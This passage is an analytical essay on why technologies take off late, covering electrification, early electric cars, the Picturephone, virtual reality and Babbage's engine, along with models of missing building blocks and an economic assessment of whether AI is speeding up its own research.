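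*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) gives the most serious reason to doubt the usual story. Industries that used a lot of power pulled ahead of other industries more quickly in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, and the gains appeared by 1900. By 1920, productivity in a power-hungry industry had grown about 10 percent faster, relative to a less power-hungry one, than it would have without hydropower nearby. Factories in these counties also reorganised work within about ten years. If reorganising was inherently slow, it should have been slow there too. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that most factories were waiting for cheap electricity.

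Their earliest results need some caution because they have figures on electricity use by city and industry only for 1920. Their estimate of the gains in 1900 relies instead on how close a county was to hydropower, at a time when motors supplied under 5 percent of factory power nationally. But Damron's evidence is consistent with theirs. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, as were those owned by corporations, which had more capital.

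Redesign was therefore probably essential to the largest gains, but it was not the bottleneck everywhere. A remote workshop first needed a power line, while a firm next to a dam might have been held back by a building that was sound but badly laid out. Some suppliers understood that customers needed more than electricity. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work for free.

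### Electric cars before and after lithium-ion

American manufacturers built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars in 1900. Ten years later petrol cars dominated the market. The usual explanation is that lead-acid batteries were heavy, stored little energy and took hours to recharge, while a driver could fill a tank with petrol in minutes. Electric cars were also expensive. By 1912 an electric roadster cost about $1,750, while a buyer could get a petrol car for $650.

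Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, challenged this explanation with data on more than 36,000 car models that American firms made between 1895 and 1942. Writing in Scientific American, they report that electric cars cost more, but not relative to their performance. The cars were small and light, and those of the 1910s averaged about 90 miles on a charge. Taalbi and Nielsen blame the electricity grid, which reached most places too late. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, summarises their estimate that electric cars might have taken 68 to 79 percent of the market if the grid had arrived twenty years earlier.

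That figure is a counterfactual estimate, so it deserves less confidence than the recorded prices and ranges. A later car offers a rough check. General Motors began leasing the EV1 in 1996, when nearly every American home had electricity. The first version used lead-acid batteries and travelled well under 100 miles on a charge. GM built only about 1,100 EV1s, including later ones with better batteries, and leased them in a few states, so this is a weak test of demand. Still, access to electricity was clearly no longer enough for electric cars to succeed. By then petrol stations were everywhere and drivers expected to go 300 miles without refuelling. Electric cars may well have lost the market around 1910 because access to electricity was poor, and their batteries may have kept them from regaining it.

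Lithium-ion batteries first improved because people wanted camcorders, laptops and phones. The EV1's original pack weighed about 530 kilograms and held 16.5 kilowatt-hours. Tesla's 2008 Roadster carried 53 kilowatt-hours in about 450 kilograms, nearly four times as much energy per kilogram, and could go more than 240 miles. Energy density had reached a useful level, but the Roadster cost about $109,000, still far too much for most buyers, and Tesla sold roughly 2,450 of them.

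Average battery prices then fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. At those prices, a battery the size of the Roadster's would have cost about $78,000 in 2010 and under $6,000 in 2025. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that people bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, including plug-in hybrids, which was a quarter of all new cars. Only about 5 percent of the cars on the world's roads were electric, because people keep cars for many years.

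This is good evidence that battery cost was the main bottleneck after 2008, with two complications. First, causation runs both ways, since large orders helped manufacturers cut costs. Second, BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest fall partly to excess manufacturing capacity and partly to a cheaper chemistry.

Government support also increased sales. Outlook Business (2026) reports that worldwide electric car sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 8 percent lower than a year earlier, after China restored part of its purchase tax and other support shrank. Battery prices had just reached a record low, so they can't explain the drop. Sales recovered in the second quarter during an energy crisis, and the IEA now expects electric cars to make up 29 percent of the year's car sales (*Quarterly sales of electric cars break records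 in several key markets*, 2026).

Charging points also matter, which gives the argument about 1910 some modern support. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) examined 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017, some of which had no charging stations at first. The results support building chargers early to encourage sales. But Norway also exempted electric cars from heavy purchase taxes, which made their prices unusually close to those of conventional cars. Chargers may increase sales less where electric cars still cost much more.

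### AT&T's Picturephone

AT&T showed a video telephone at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and then opened public booths in three cities, where a three-minute call could cost $27, according to Digital Trends. It started its first commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970 (Young, 2020, *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*). The company expected 100,000 sets by 1975 and three million by the mid-1980s, but Pittsburgh had 33 after a year, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. Gizmodo reports that the service cost about $169 a month, nearly $1,000 in today's money, and had 100 subscribers nationwide in 1973. Development had cost $500 million, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*.

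The Picturephone's moving pictures took up roughly as much capacity as a few hundred voice calls, which helps to explain its price. But A. Michael Noll, who had worked at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, concluded that neither technology nor cost had much to do with its failure. In *Anatomy of a failure*, he argued that seeing the other person added little to an ordinary call, and that some users may have liked the telephone less with a camera on it.

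The historian Kenneth Lipartito also rejects technical immaturity as a sufficient explanation. In *Picturephone and the information age* (2003), he treats failure as a judgement that people made about the system in particular circumstances. In *The Bell System Technical Journal* (1971), Bell's engineers described a network that would carry drawings as well as faces, connect customers to computers and link groups in conference rooms. People now do all of these things, mostly over networks that AT&T did not plan. NYU Poly Archives' *Illusion of Failure* quotes Lipartito's remark that when such a project fails, "others continue along the same road".

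The Picturephone also had too few users. With 33 sets in Pittsburgh, a subscriber could make video calls to at most 32 others in the city, while an ordinary telephone could reach almost anyone. Other users are a complement that engineers cannot build into the device, and a high price makes them harder to recruit. This weakens Noll's argument a little, because customers never had the chance to find out how much they would value video calls if everybody they knew could take one.

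Later events help separate some of these causes. In 1992 AT&T tried again with the VideoPhone 2500, a colour model that used an ordinary telephone line and needed no special subscription. It cost about $1,500 and showed jerky pictures, and it also failed. By the 2010s laptops and phones had cameras and video calls cost almost nothing, so price was no longer an obstacle and the shortage of other users had mostly ended. Many people made video calls to distant relatives, but offices still relied on telephone calls and in-person meetings.

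Then the pandemic kept people at home. Zoom, a video-calling service, reported 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and 300 million in April 2020, counting a person again for each meeting. Cameras and networks hardly changed in those four months, but people's circumstances did, and video now offered something that a voice call or a trip to the office could not. Cheap broadband was probably necessary for video calling on this scale, but it wasn't sufficient, since businesses had already had it for years.

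### Virtual reality

Virtual reality headsets place a screen in front of each eye and change the picture as the head turns. The idea attracted great interest in the early 1990s, but the products were poor. Forte's VFX1, a 1995 headset for PC gamers, cost about $700 and showed each eye a colour image of 263 by 230 pixels. It tracked which way the wearer was looking but not whether they leaned forward. Nintendo's Virtual Boy, from the same year, showed only red images and sat on a table stand. Nintendo sold about 770,000 and withdrew it within a year.

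The parts then improved enormously, largely because smartphones created a market for small, sharp screens, motion sensors and efficient processors. In 2014 the start-up Oculus released a development kit that used the front panel of a Samsung phone. Facebook, now Meta, bought Oculus that year for about $2 billion. Meta's Quest 3, released in 2023 for $499, has about 75 times as many pixels per eye as the VFX1. It tracks the wearer's movement through a room and needs no separate computer.

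Unusually, in this case an expert listed the missing parts before they arrived. In January 2014 Michael Abrash, then at the games company Valve, told developers what a headset would need to make people feel they were somewhere else. Among other things, it had to show a field of view of at least 80 degrees, refresh the picture about 95 times a second and respond to movement within about 20 milliseconds. He expected such headsets within two years. The first came out in 2016, roughly as he had predicted, and users reported the feeling he had described.

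Mark Zuckerberg said in 2017 that he wanted a billion people in virtual reality, but mass use did not follow. Meta told its staff in early 2023 that it had sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets, but that recent buyers were using them less than early buyers had. Counterpoint Research estimated that worldwide shipments of virtual-reality headsets fell 12 percent in 2024, the third annual fall in a row, and another 14 percent in the first half of 2025. Apple's Vision Pro, which had far better screens and cost $3,499, sold only a few hundred thousand units in 2024. In January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the jobs in the division that makes its headsets.

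These figures are evidence against the common assumption that people would buy headsets in large numbers once the experience was convincing. They don't refute Abrash, who was listing what a convincing experience would need and made no promise about sales. A defender of the assumption can fairly reply that other building blocks are still missing. The Quest 3 weighs half a kilogram, some wearers feel sick when the picture moves and their body doesn't, and few programs give people a reason to put the headset on every day. But somebody could have added these problems to the list in 2014, and the list can't predict anything if people extend it after every disappointment.

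Most people may also not want to cover their eyes for long. Sales of the smart glasses that Meta makes with EssilorLuxottica suggest this. EssilorLuxottica reported sales of more than seven million pairs in 2025, and most of the models sold so far have a camera, speakers and an AI assistant but no display. The glasses need much less from their components than a headset does, just as Palm's Pilot needed less than the Newton, and they look like ordinary glasses.

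### Babbage's engine and Victorian machining

Charles Babbage began designing a machine to calculate mathematical tables in 1821. Navigators, astronomers and insurers relied on printed tables that contained many errors. His Difference Engine used a method that needs only addition. For example, the gaps between the square numbers 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. Adding 2 to the last gap gives 9, and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25. More complicated formulas need more layers of gaps, but the machine can still calculate them using only addition.

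The British government spent about £17,500 on Charles Babbage's first Difference Engine, roughly the price of 22 steam locomotives. The toolmaker Joseph Clement produced some 12,000 of the 25,000 parts, then stopped work in 1833 after a dispute with Babbage over money. Between 1847 and 1849 Babbage designed a simpler machine, Difference Engine No. 2, with about 8,000 parts, but nobody built it in his lifetime. A popular explanation was that Victorian workshops could not cut metal accurately enough.

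The Science Museum in London tested this explanation by building a machine from Babbage's drawings. Measurements of surviving parts showed that Clement had worked to about two thousandths of an inch. A team under the curator Doron Swade used materials close to those of the period and made the parts with modern tools, but to tolerances no finer than Clement's. They had to correct several mistakes in the drawings and spent months clearing jams. In November 1991 the calculating section, which has about 4,000 parts, completed its first full calculation without an error. It handles 31-digit numbers and seven layers of differences. The museum finished the printing mechanism, with another 4,000 parts, in 2002.

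The result is strong evidence that accuracy was not the obstacle, but it does not show that Victorian machining was good enough in every respect. The design needs hundreds of nearly identical parts, which modern machine tools can repeat cheaply. Clement's workshop made such parts slowly, and their great expense was a large part of the quarrel. The museum also had a finished design, steady management and no need to earn money from the tables. A fairer test of cost would be to make a few dozen wheels with the tools of the 1840s and record how long it took.

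Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, read about Babbage's engine and completed a smaller one in 1853, with much cruder workmanship. An observatory in Albany, New York, bought it, and the British government ordered a second machine that helped produce life-insurance tables in 1864. Both machines worked, although they needed a lot of attention, but hardly anyone else wanted one. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, had told the government in 1842 that Babbage's engine was worthless, and human calculators continued to produce tables at a price their customers would pay. Even if Babbage had finished his engine, he would probably have found very few buyers.

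### Selection on outcome

A list of inventions that failed early and succeeded later can't show that early failure is a promising sign, because its author chose the cases knowing how they ended. Researchers call this selection on outcome. A persuasive list is easy to make, since the Treo led to the iPhone era, the Picturephone came before Zoom, and the electric car returned after a century.

The list shows how often successful technologies had failed precursors. A forecaster needs to know how often failed precursors led to success, which can be a very different number. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 technologies reached mass use and 90 of them had an early version that failed. If no other product had failed early, 100 percent of early failures would have led to success. If another 2,910 products had failed and never come back, the list of 90 successes would be the same, but the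 rate would be 90 out of 3,000, or 3 percent.

The same problem affects arguments about AI that draw on steam and electricity. Roots of Progress (2024), a newsletter on the history of technology, describes how engines and electric motors took decades or longer to replace older methods, and guesses that AI will also take decades. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, notes that computing raised productivity faster than steam had, and thinks AI may do so faster still. Both compare AI with technologies that eventually transformed the economy. This is reasonable if AI will do so too and the only question is when, but the comparison can't show that it will. It may also be a poor guide to how long the change will take, since writers tend to remember dramatic delays and overlook technologies that spread easily.

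Later events can also change whether a failed technology counts as a precursor or a dead end. Before the pandemic, Invention & Technology called the Picturephone a "solution in search of a problem" and said that face-to-face video had only a modest market. On that evidence the Picturephone was a dead end, but anybody classifying it after 2020 would count it as a precursor. Virtual reality might be reclassified in the same way, or it might not.

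A technology's success depends on where it is introduced as well as when. France's Teletel service, which let people use a simple terminal to look up information and exchange messages over the telephone network, became enormously popular in the 1980s. Feenberg's *From Information to Communication* points out that Teletel used no technology that was unavailable in the countries where similar services failed. France's telephone authority had given the terminals away, which solved the problem that caused the Picturephone to fail. Whether a historian judged the technology ready would therefore depend on which country they studied.

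A fair sample would have to start from a list made before the results were known, such as the catalogue of the 1992 Comdex show, where IBM demonstrated the Simon's prototype. A researcher would take every new kind of product in it, including forgotten ones, and define in advance what counts as mass use and as a later version of the same idea. Without those definitions, almost any success could be traced back to something in the catalogue. The researcher would then use reviews and company papers from the time to identify the faults people saw in each product, and check which were later fixed.

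The most informative products would be those that still didn't sell after their faults disappeared. They are also the hardest to find, because companies throw away the records of abandoned products and few people write their histories. Virtual reality is still struggling, so it should go into the sample as a technology that has not succeeded in the thirty-one years since the VFX1. Calling it a failure or an early success would mean guessing how it will turn out.

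## Models of technologies that depend on several building blocks

The idea behind the smartphone story is that a product takes off when the last of its building blocks is ready. If Tᵢ is the date at which block i becomes good enough, a product with n blocks takes off at T = max(T₁, …, Tₙ). Improving a block that would not have arrived last does not change T. Sales alone would therefore show no progress while four out of five blocks went from unusable to excellent.

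Suppose a product needs five building blocks that develop independently, and each has an 80 percent chance of being ready by a given year. The chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. An analyst who correctly concludes that each block will probably be ready, and infers that the product will be too, would be wrong about two times out of three.

Suppose that each block takes ten years to arrive on average, and that it is no more likely to arrive next month after a long wait than after a short one (an exponential waiting time). With five blocks outstanding, the first arrives after two years on average, because any of the five could come first. The next three take another 2.5, 3.3 and 5 years, and the last takes 10, for a total of 22.8 years. When four of the five blocks are ready, the expected wait is still ten years, the same as for any single block at the start.

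Ten years is an average, with a one in ten chance that the last block arrives within about a year and a one in ten chance that it takes more than 23. A product with nearly everything in place could be about to take off or could need another generation, so it matters a great deal whether Altman's "all of the technological pieces" means all or nearly all.

An exponential distribution is a good model of the wait for a discovery that nobody yet knows how to make, but a poor model of the wait for cheaper batteries. Lithium-ion pack prices halved about every four years between 2010 and 2025. If that trend held, a carmaker who needed packs at a quarter of the current price could expect to wait roughly eight years. When a product needs both cheaper batteries and an unknown discovery, its arrival is about as hard to predict as the discovery, unless the discovery comes early.

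### Shared trends, substitutes and directed research

The figure of 22.8 years depends on every block being necessary and on no block affecting another. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time. It keeps the average of ten years per block, so each block has an 80 percent chance of being ready within about 16 years.

| Assumption | Chance that the product is ready after 16 years | Expected wait |
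|---|---|---|
| Five independent blocks, all needed | 33% | 22.8 years |
| One shared trend makes all five ready on the same date | 80% | 10 years |
| Each block has two independent routes, and either will do | 82% | 11.4 years |
| Any four of the five blocks are enough | 74% | 12.8 years |
| Researchers all move to whatever is unfinished | 90% | 10 years |

Shared trends were important for phones because memory, storage and processors all depended on better chips, and so behaved more like one block than three. But a shared trend also makes it more likely that all the blocks are late together. If one trend governs all five blocks, there is a 20 percent chance that none of them is ready after 16 years, compared with about one in 3,000 if the blocks are independent.

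Designers can work around a slow block by using a substitute, as the first iPhone did with Wi-Fi where the mobile network was too slow. They can also leave out the slowest block, as Palm did with the recognition of ordinary handwriting. In the table, leaving out the slowest block shortens the expected wait by ten years, more than any plausible improvement to the other four blocks could.

In the last row, researchers can work equally well on any block, so the total search effort stays constant and each block arrives two years after the one before. Real specialists can't switch so easily, since a battery chemist can't do much to help a team write a browser. Money moves more easily than expertise, and it usually flows towards a known bottleneck once the rest of a product looks promising. The actual effect is probably somewhere between the first row and the last.

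### How one invention affects the next

All of these calculations assume that somebody knows which blocks are needed. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg collected cases in which even the inventors did not know. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because light had never been important in communications. Optical fibre existed in the early 1960s, but in a form too primitive to carry telephone calls. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, which used lasers, carried 40,000 in 1988. Someone listing the missing parts of the telephone system in 1960 would probably have left out both the laser and optical fibre.

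Experts can also misjudge a building block that they have correctly identified. In 1940 a committee of America's National Academy of Sciences considered whether gas turbines could power aircraft. It rightly focused on weight, but concluded that a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when existing engines weighed slightly more than one. Within a year, British engineers were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, almost forty times lighter than the committee had thought possible.

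Rosenberg thought that an invention often prompts people to look for others that complement it. In the notation above, an early T₁ can bring T₂ forward, though how far has varied a lot. After dynamos made electricity cheaper in the 1880s, manufacturers began using it to produce aluminium almost at once, while the electric motor took much longer to become common. Sometimes the complement comes from another field. Airlines save fuel by using computers to plan routes around high-altitude winds, but this also required weather satellites, which came many years after the first computers. In *An Overview of Innovation*, Kline and Rosenberg include the market environment as well as the hardware in the system that has to change.

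The standard a new product has to meet can also rise as the older technology improves. Shipbuilders made some of their greatest improvements to wooden sailing ships between 1850 and 1880, after iron steamships had appeared, and cut the crew the ships needed by two-thirds. Rosenberg admits that the timing may be a coincidence. If competition did prompt the improvements, then whether a new technology is ready depends partly on how it compares with what customers already use. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor later built this idea into a framework for predicting how fast one technology replaces another.

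Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal, and he deliberately chose inventions that became important, so his examples can't show how often a complement never arrives.

### Why nobody may want to go first

*General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, analyzes what happens when the blocks belong to different firms. It became a standard reference after its publication in 1995. Their argument rests on a feature of general-purpose technologies they call "innovational complementarities", meaning that each improvement makes research more profitable in the sectors that use the technology. They credit Rosenberg's 1979 essay *Technological interdependence in the American economy* with shaping their approach.

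Suppose one company makes chips and another puts them in washing machines. The washing-machine maker chooses a, how advanced its product is, to maximize π(w, z, a) − C(a), where w is the price of a chip, z is its quality, π is the washing-machine maker's earnings before research costs, and C is the cost of its research. The crucial assumption is that ∂²π/∂z∂a is positive, so a better chip raises the return on additional washing-machine research. Better washing machines then increase the demand for good chips, which gives the chip maker a reason to improve them again.

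The same link can keep both firms from investing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new chip and a washing machine designed around it each cost $60 million to develop. Together they bring in $200 million, which the firms split equally, but neither is worth anything alone. If both firms invest, each makes a profit of $40 million. A firm that invests alone loses its $60 million, so both may reasonably decide not to invest. An observer would then see two missing building blocks, even though both were technically possible.

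Even firms that trust each other may invest too little. A chip maker recovers its research costs by charging more than a chip costs to produce, and the higher price reduces what its customers gain from their own research. Charging only the production cost would give customers the right incentive to do research but leave the chip maker with none. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that ordinary buying and selling leads to "too little, too late" innovation on both sides. Their proof relies on an assumption, which they consider plausible but not certain, about how the firms share the gains from better quality.

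A second problem arises when many sectors use the technology. Each sector benefits when the others buy more chips, because higher sales fund better chips, but no buyer takes this benefit to the others into account. A very large customer can overcome this problem. The American military bought advanced electronics in the 1950s and 1960s and accepted part of the risk, and AT&T and IBM also paid for improvements that other industries later used. DoCoMo's control over handsets and payments probably did something similar for i-mode.

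In the last-block model, the date when each block becomes ready doesn't depend on what firms expect. If each date instead depends on what other firms expect, several blocks can stay unready for years and then arrive close together after one big order or one convincing product. The wait for takeoff is then harder to predict, but it may be easier to shorten, because a contract or a guaranteed purchase can partly substitute for a scientific discovery.

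### How a component gains or loses value

Firms also have to decide which component to acquire first, and the best choice depends on what they already have. In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016) measured this by treating 381 ingredients as components and 56,498 recipes as products. They defined an ingredient's usefulness as the number of recipes a cook could make with it but not without it.

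In a kitchen with all 381 ingredients, cayenne is more useful than cocoa because it appears in 7,950 recipes, compared with 4,801 for cocoa. In a kitchen with a random third of the ingredients, a cook can make only about 600 recipes, and cocoa becomes more useful. The cook can still make about 1.8 percent of the cocoa recipes, or roughly 86, but only 0.5 percent of the cayenne recipes, or roughly 40. Recipes with cayenne need 10.6 ingredients on average and those with cocoa need 7.2, so a small kitchen is more likely to lack something a cayenne recipe requires.

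In general, the number of products with s components that can be made using a given component grows roughly as n^(s−1), where n is the number of different components available. Doubling n therefore multiplies the number of three-part products that use the component by about four, and the number of ten-part products by about 512. A component used mainly in complicated products can seem nearly useless for a long time and then become essential without being improved.

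Fink and colleagues found few such reversals among letters used to make English words, more among recipe ingredients, and many among 993 software tools used in 1,158 products. They also compared a short-sighted strategy, which always takes the component most useful now, with one that takes the components that would be most useful at the end. For recipes, the short-sighted strategy led by a factor of two at first and finished behind by the same factor. For software, it led about tenfold early on but eventually lost there too.

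Multi-touch fits this pattern, because it became far more valuable once phones had the memory, screen and battery to use it. But the recipe experiment leaves out most of what makes timing difficult. The set of recipes is fixed in advance, every recipe counts the same, and the experiment doesn't consider whether customers like the results. The software data came from products that existed, so they don't include combinations that developers tried and abandoned.

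Firms can also package several components as one. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) gives an example with a tiny alphabet in which the word "ad" becomes a building block. Someone who draws one block at random can then make 3.2 times as many words on average, and someone who draws two can make 1.6 times as many. With three or more draws, the packaged block reduces the number of words. So a packaged component is most valuable to people who have few others, which may be why small firms are often glad to rent software that a large firm would rather build.

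### When a product can help to build its own parts

The most serious objection to comparing AI with the smartphone is that AI may produce some of its own missing building blocks and so avoid the long waits that held back earlier technologies. A touchscreen could not design a better battery, but AI models can already write code and run experiments for the people building their successors.

Suppose we extend the last-block model so that every time a block arrives, work on the remaining ones speeds up by 50 percent. The expected wait for five blocks falls from 22.8 years to 8.6, and the wait for the last one falls from ten years to two. These shorter waits depend on AI being able to speed up every block. If AI instead finishes four of them immediately but can't speed up the fifth, perhaps because it is a power line or a change in the law, the expected wait is still ten years.

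Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize to automate all work, think the slower blocks matter most. In an interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Besiroglu said that calling AI's future an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines were important, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed too. Erdil expected AI that could do every remote job around 2045, and Besiroglu somewhat earlier. Both still expect explosive economic growth once the building blocks are in place.

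Their argument about timing resembles the last-block model. Besiroglu counted roughly one major advance every three years over the previous decade, such as mastering games, language and then reasoning. Each had needed about a thousandfold increase in computing power. He thought AI still lacked several abilities, including acting independently and staying coherent over very long tasks, and that the world could afford perhaps another thousandfold or ten-thousandfold increase. If each advance kept needing a thousandfold increase, that would be enough for only about one more.

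Patel replied that turning a language model into a chatbot had taken only about 1 percent more computing, and that adding reasoning had also taken little, so getting models to act independently might be just as easy. Besiroglu answered that these steps looked easy only because researchers had spent years building what they depended on. Anyone trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have found it impossible. Both can be right, because a component can become easy to add once the harder ones are in place, and it is hard to know beforehand whether the next one will be easy too.

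Part of the interview is out of date. Erdil thought AI systems at the time could not even book a flight properly, though he expected them to manage it by the end of 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 new models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on the same optimisation problem. The models still failed most complex debugging problems. So long tasks have become less of an obstacle, but Erdil's broader point was that a job contains many tasks and that doing one of them well doesn't replace the worker.

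Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a fuller case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products and getting people to adopt them, and they argue that each step has its own limits. A better model does not by itself reorganise a hospital or shorten a safety review. Developers also need experience from real use, which they can gather only gradually where mistakes are dangerous, as the makers of self-driving cars found.

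Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid change, disagreed in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that people had taken up chatbots unusually fast, including professionals who used them for serious work without waiting for their employers to reorganise. More importantly, they argued that AI research could speed up before the rest of the economy adopted much AI, because an AI company can give its researchers new models the day they are ready. If this produced much more capable systems, those systems could help remove the obstacles to adoption elsewhere.

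The two sides are partly discussing different building blocks. History supports Narayanan and Kapoor well on complements such as reorganised work, as the factory owners of the 1890s showed. Their examples are much less informative about research inside an AI company, where the user and the maker are the same firm and an experiment on a computer can finish overnight. The reply is persuasive about how a loop of AI speeding up AI research could start, but it still needs evidence that the loop is strong enough to continue without ever more chips and people, which can be estimated at least roughly.

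### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and eight other economists ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires better algorithms to produce more capable models, which then help researchers find better algorithms. This feedback must be strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

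Their test multiplies three quantities and asks whether the result is more than one:

- **Return to research:** how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. They estimate this as 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort going into them had both been roughly tripling each year.
- **Response of capability:** how much better models become when algorithms improve. They measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, and estimate that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
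- **Response of research:** how much more research gets done when models gain one point. Almost no direct evidence exists for this.

The first two numbers determine how large the third must be. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least 1 percent for the loop to sustain itself. One point must therefore increase research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make the company's researchers about 15 percent more productive.

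For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out to about 9 percent per point, well below the 15 percent threshold, which would have required about a tenfold gain. The economists think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. People's productivity is only one part of research, which also needs chips to run experiments.

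The conclusion that AI has not reached self-sustaining acceleration is reasonable but fragile. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, based on a 2024 estimate. A newer estimate by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, which the economists also list, is ten times. Using ten in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 7, below the 9 percent they calculate. But research effort has probably also been growing faster, as companies run more AI agents, which would push the threshold back up. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have been worth more than the earlier ones.

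Two of the economists made much the same point about their own numbers in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, calling the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed several reasons why growth might accelerate only briefly and then fade, but found none overwhelming and would not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

One of those reasons is another form of the last-block problem. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test and progress then slows until somebody improves the rest. They also think AI might become very good at research on algorithms without becoming much better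 at other work. Progress inside AI companies could then speed up with little effect on the wider economy.

Chips could be another bottleneck. Some algorithms help only when a company has enough computing power, so without new chips, a clever AI researcher might design methods that nobody has the computing power to use. Cunningham and colleagues note that past algorithms may have worked best at large scale because companies kept getting more chips and designed algorithms to use them. If so, researchers with a fixed supply might find different improvements. Revenue from more capable AI can also pay for more chips, but that takes longer, and the data centres that house them can face local opposition, which contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

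*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay to this kind of model. A better AI helps with research only after a company has finished, tested and deployed it, and some of the benefit may be lost in the process. Because of this delay, a strong feedback loop that takes a year to complete could show little acceleration for several years, while a weaker one that takes a month would show its effect sooner.

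### What AI companies measure

Most of the figures that the companies publish about their own use of AI have risen sharply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) describes how the company's staff first wrote code by hand, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and by 2025 were using agents that could edit entire files. Claude now writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview of its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The number of lines each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

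Lines of code are a poor measure of research. An agent may write fifty lines where a person would have written ten, and a large program can test a bad idea. The eightfold rise in code is twice the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated a smaller gain, between 1.4 and 2 times. These productivity figures are all people's estimates of their own speed, which can be badly wrong.

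Anthropic also compared Claude's choices about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers, which comes closer to measuring judgement. Claude models from 2025 chose better about half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. This is a substantial change, but choosing the next step well is only part of running a research project, and Anthropic designed the comparison itself.

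In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, but without the starting figure outsiders can't tell whether it is now large. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guessed that the last jump came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model.

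At $600 a day, a researcher would use about $150,000 worth of AI over 250 working days, so OpenAI evidently thinks its agents are useful. But this spending doesn't show whether the agents are making discoveries, because it would also rise if researchers were running many more experiments that led nowhere. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI models, because these shares would allow a much better estimate of how strong the loop is.

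In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues consider AI's effect on AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability. They think AI companies are best placed to track this effect, but that each may be unwilling to publish its figures before its competitors do. They suggest that the companies agree on common measures, either voluntarily or with a government's help.

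A randomised trial would give better evidence than any of the current figures, and Cunningham and colleagues request one. A company could give its newest model to a random selection of its researchers and leave the rest with the previous one for a few months. If the models were one index point apart, the group with the newest model would need to produce about 15 percent more research to reach the economists' threshold. The company would first have to decide how to measure research output, and with a few hundred researchers it might struggle to tell a difference of that size from luck.

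## Statistics on how long takeoff takes

The ten-year waits in these models are made up. Researchers in marketing and economics have measured real waits by dating the takeoff of each product in a sample. Their typical figures range from six to 45 years because the studies counted different things.

### Falling prices

In *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), Golder and Tellis studied 31 kinds of household durables, goods that people buy once and use for years. They found that early sales usually stayed low for years and then jumped, by more than 400 percent on average, instead of following the smooth curve that marketing textbooks drew.

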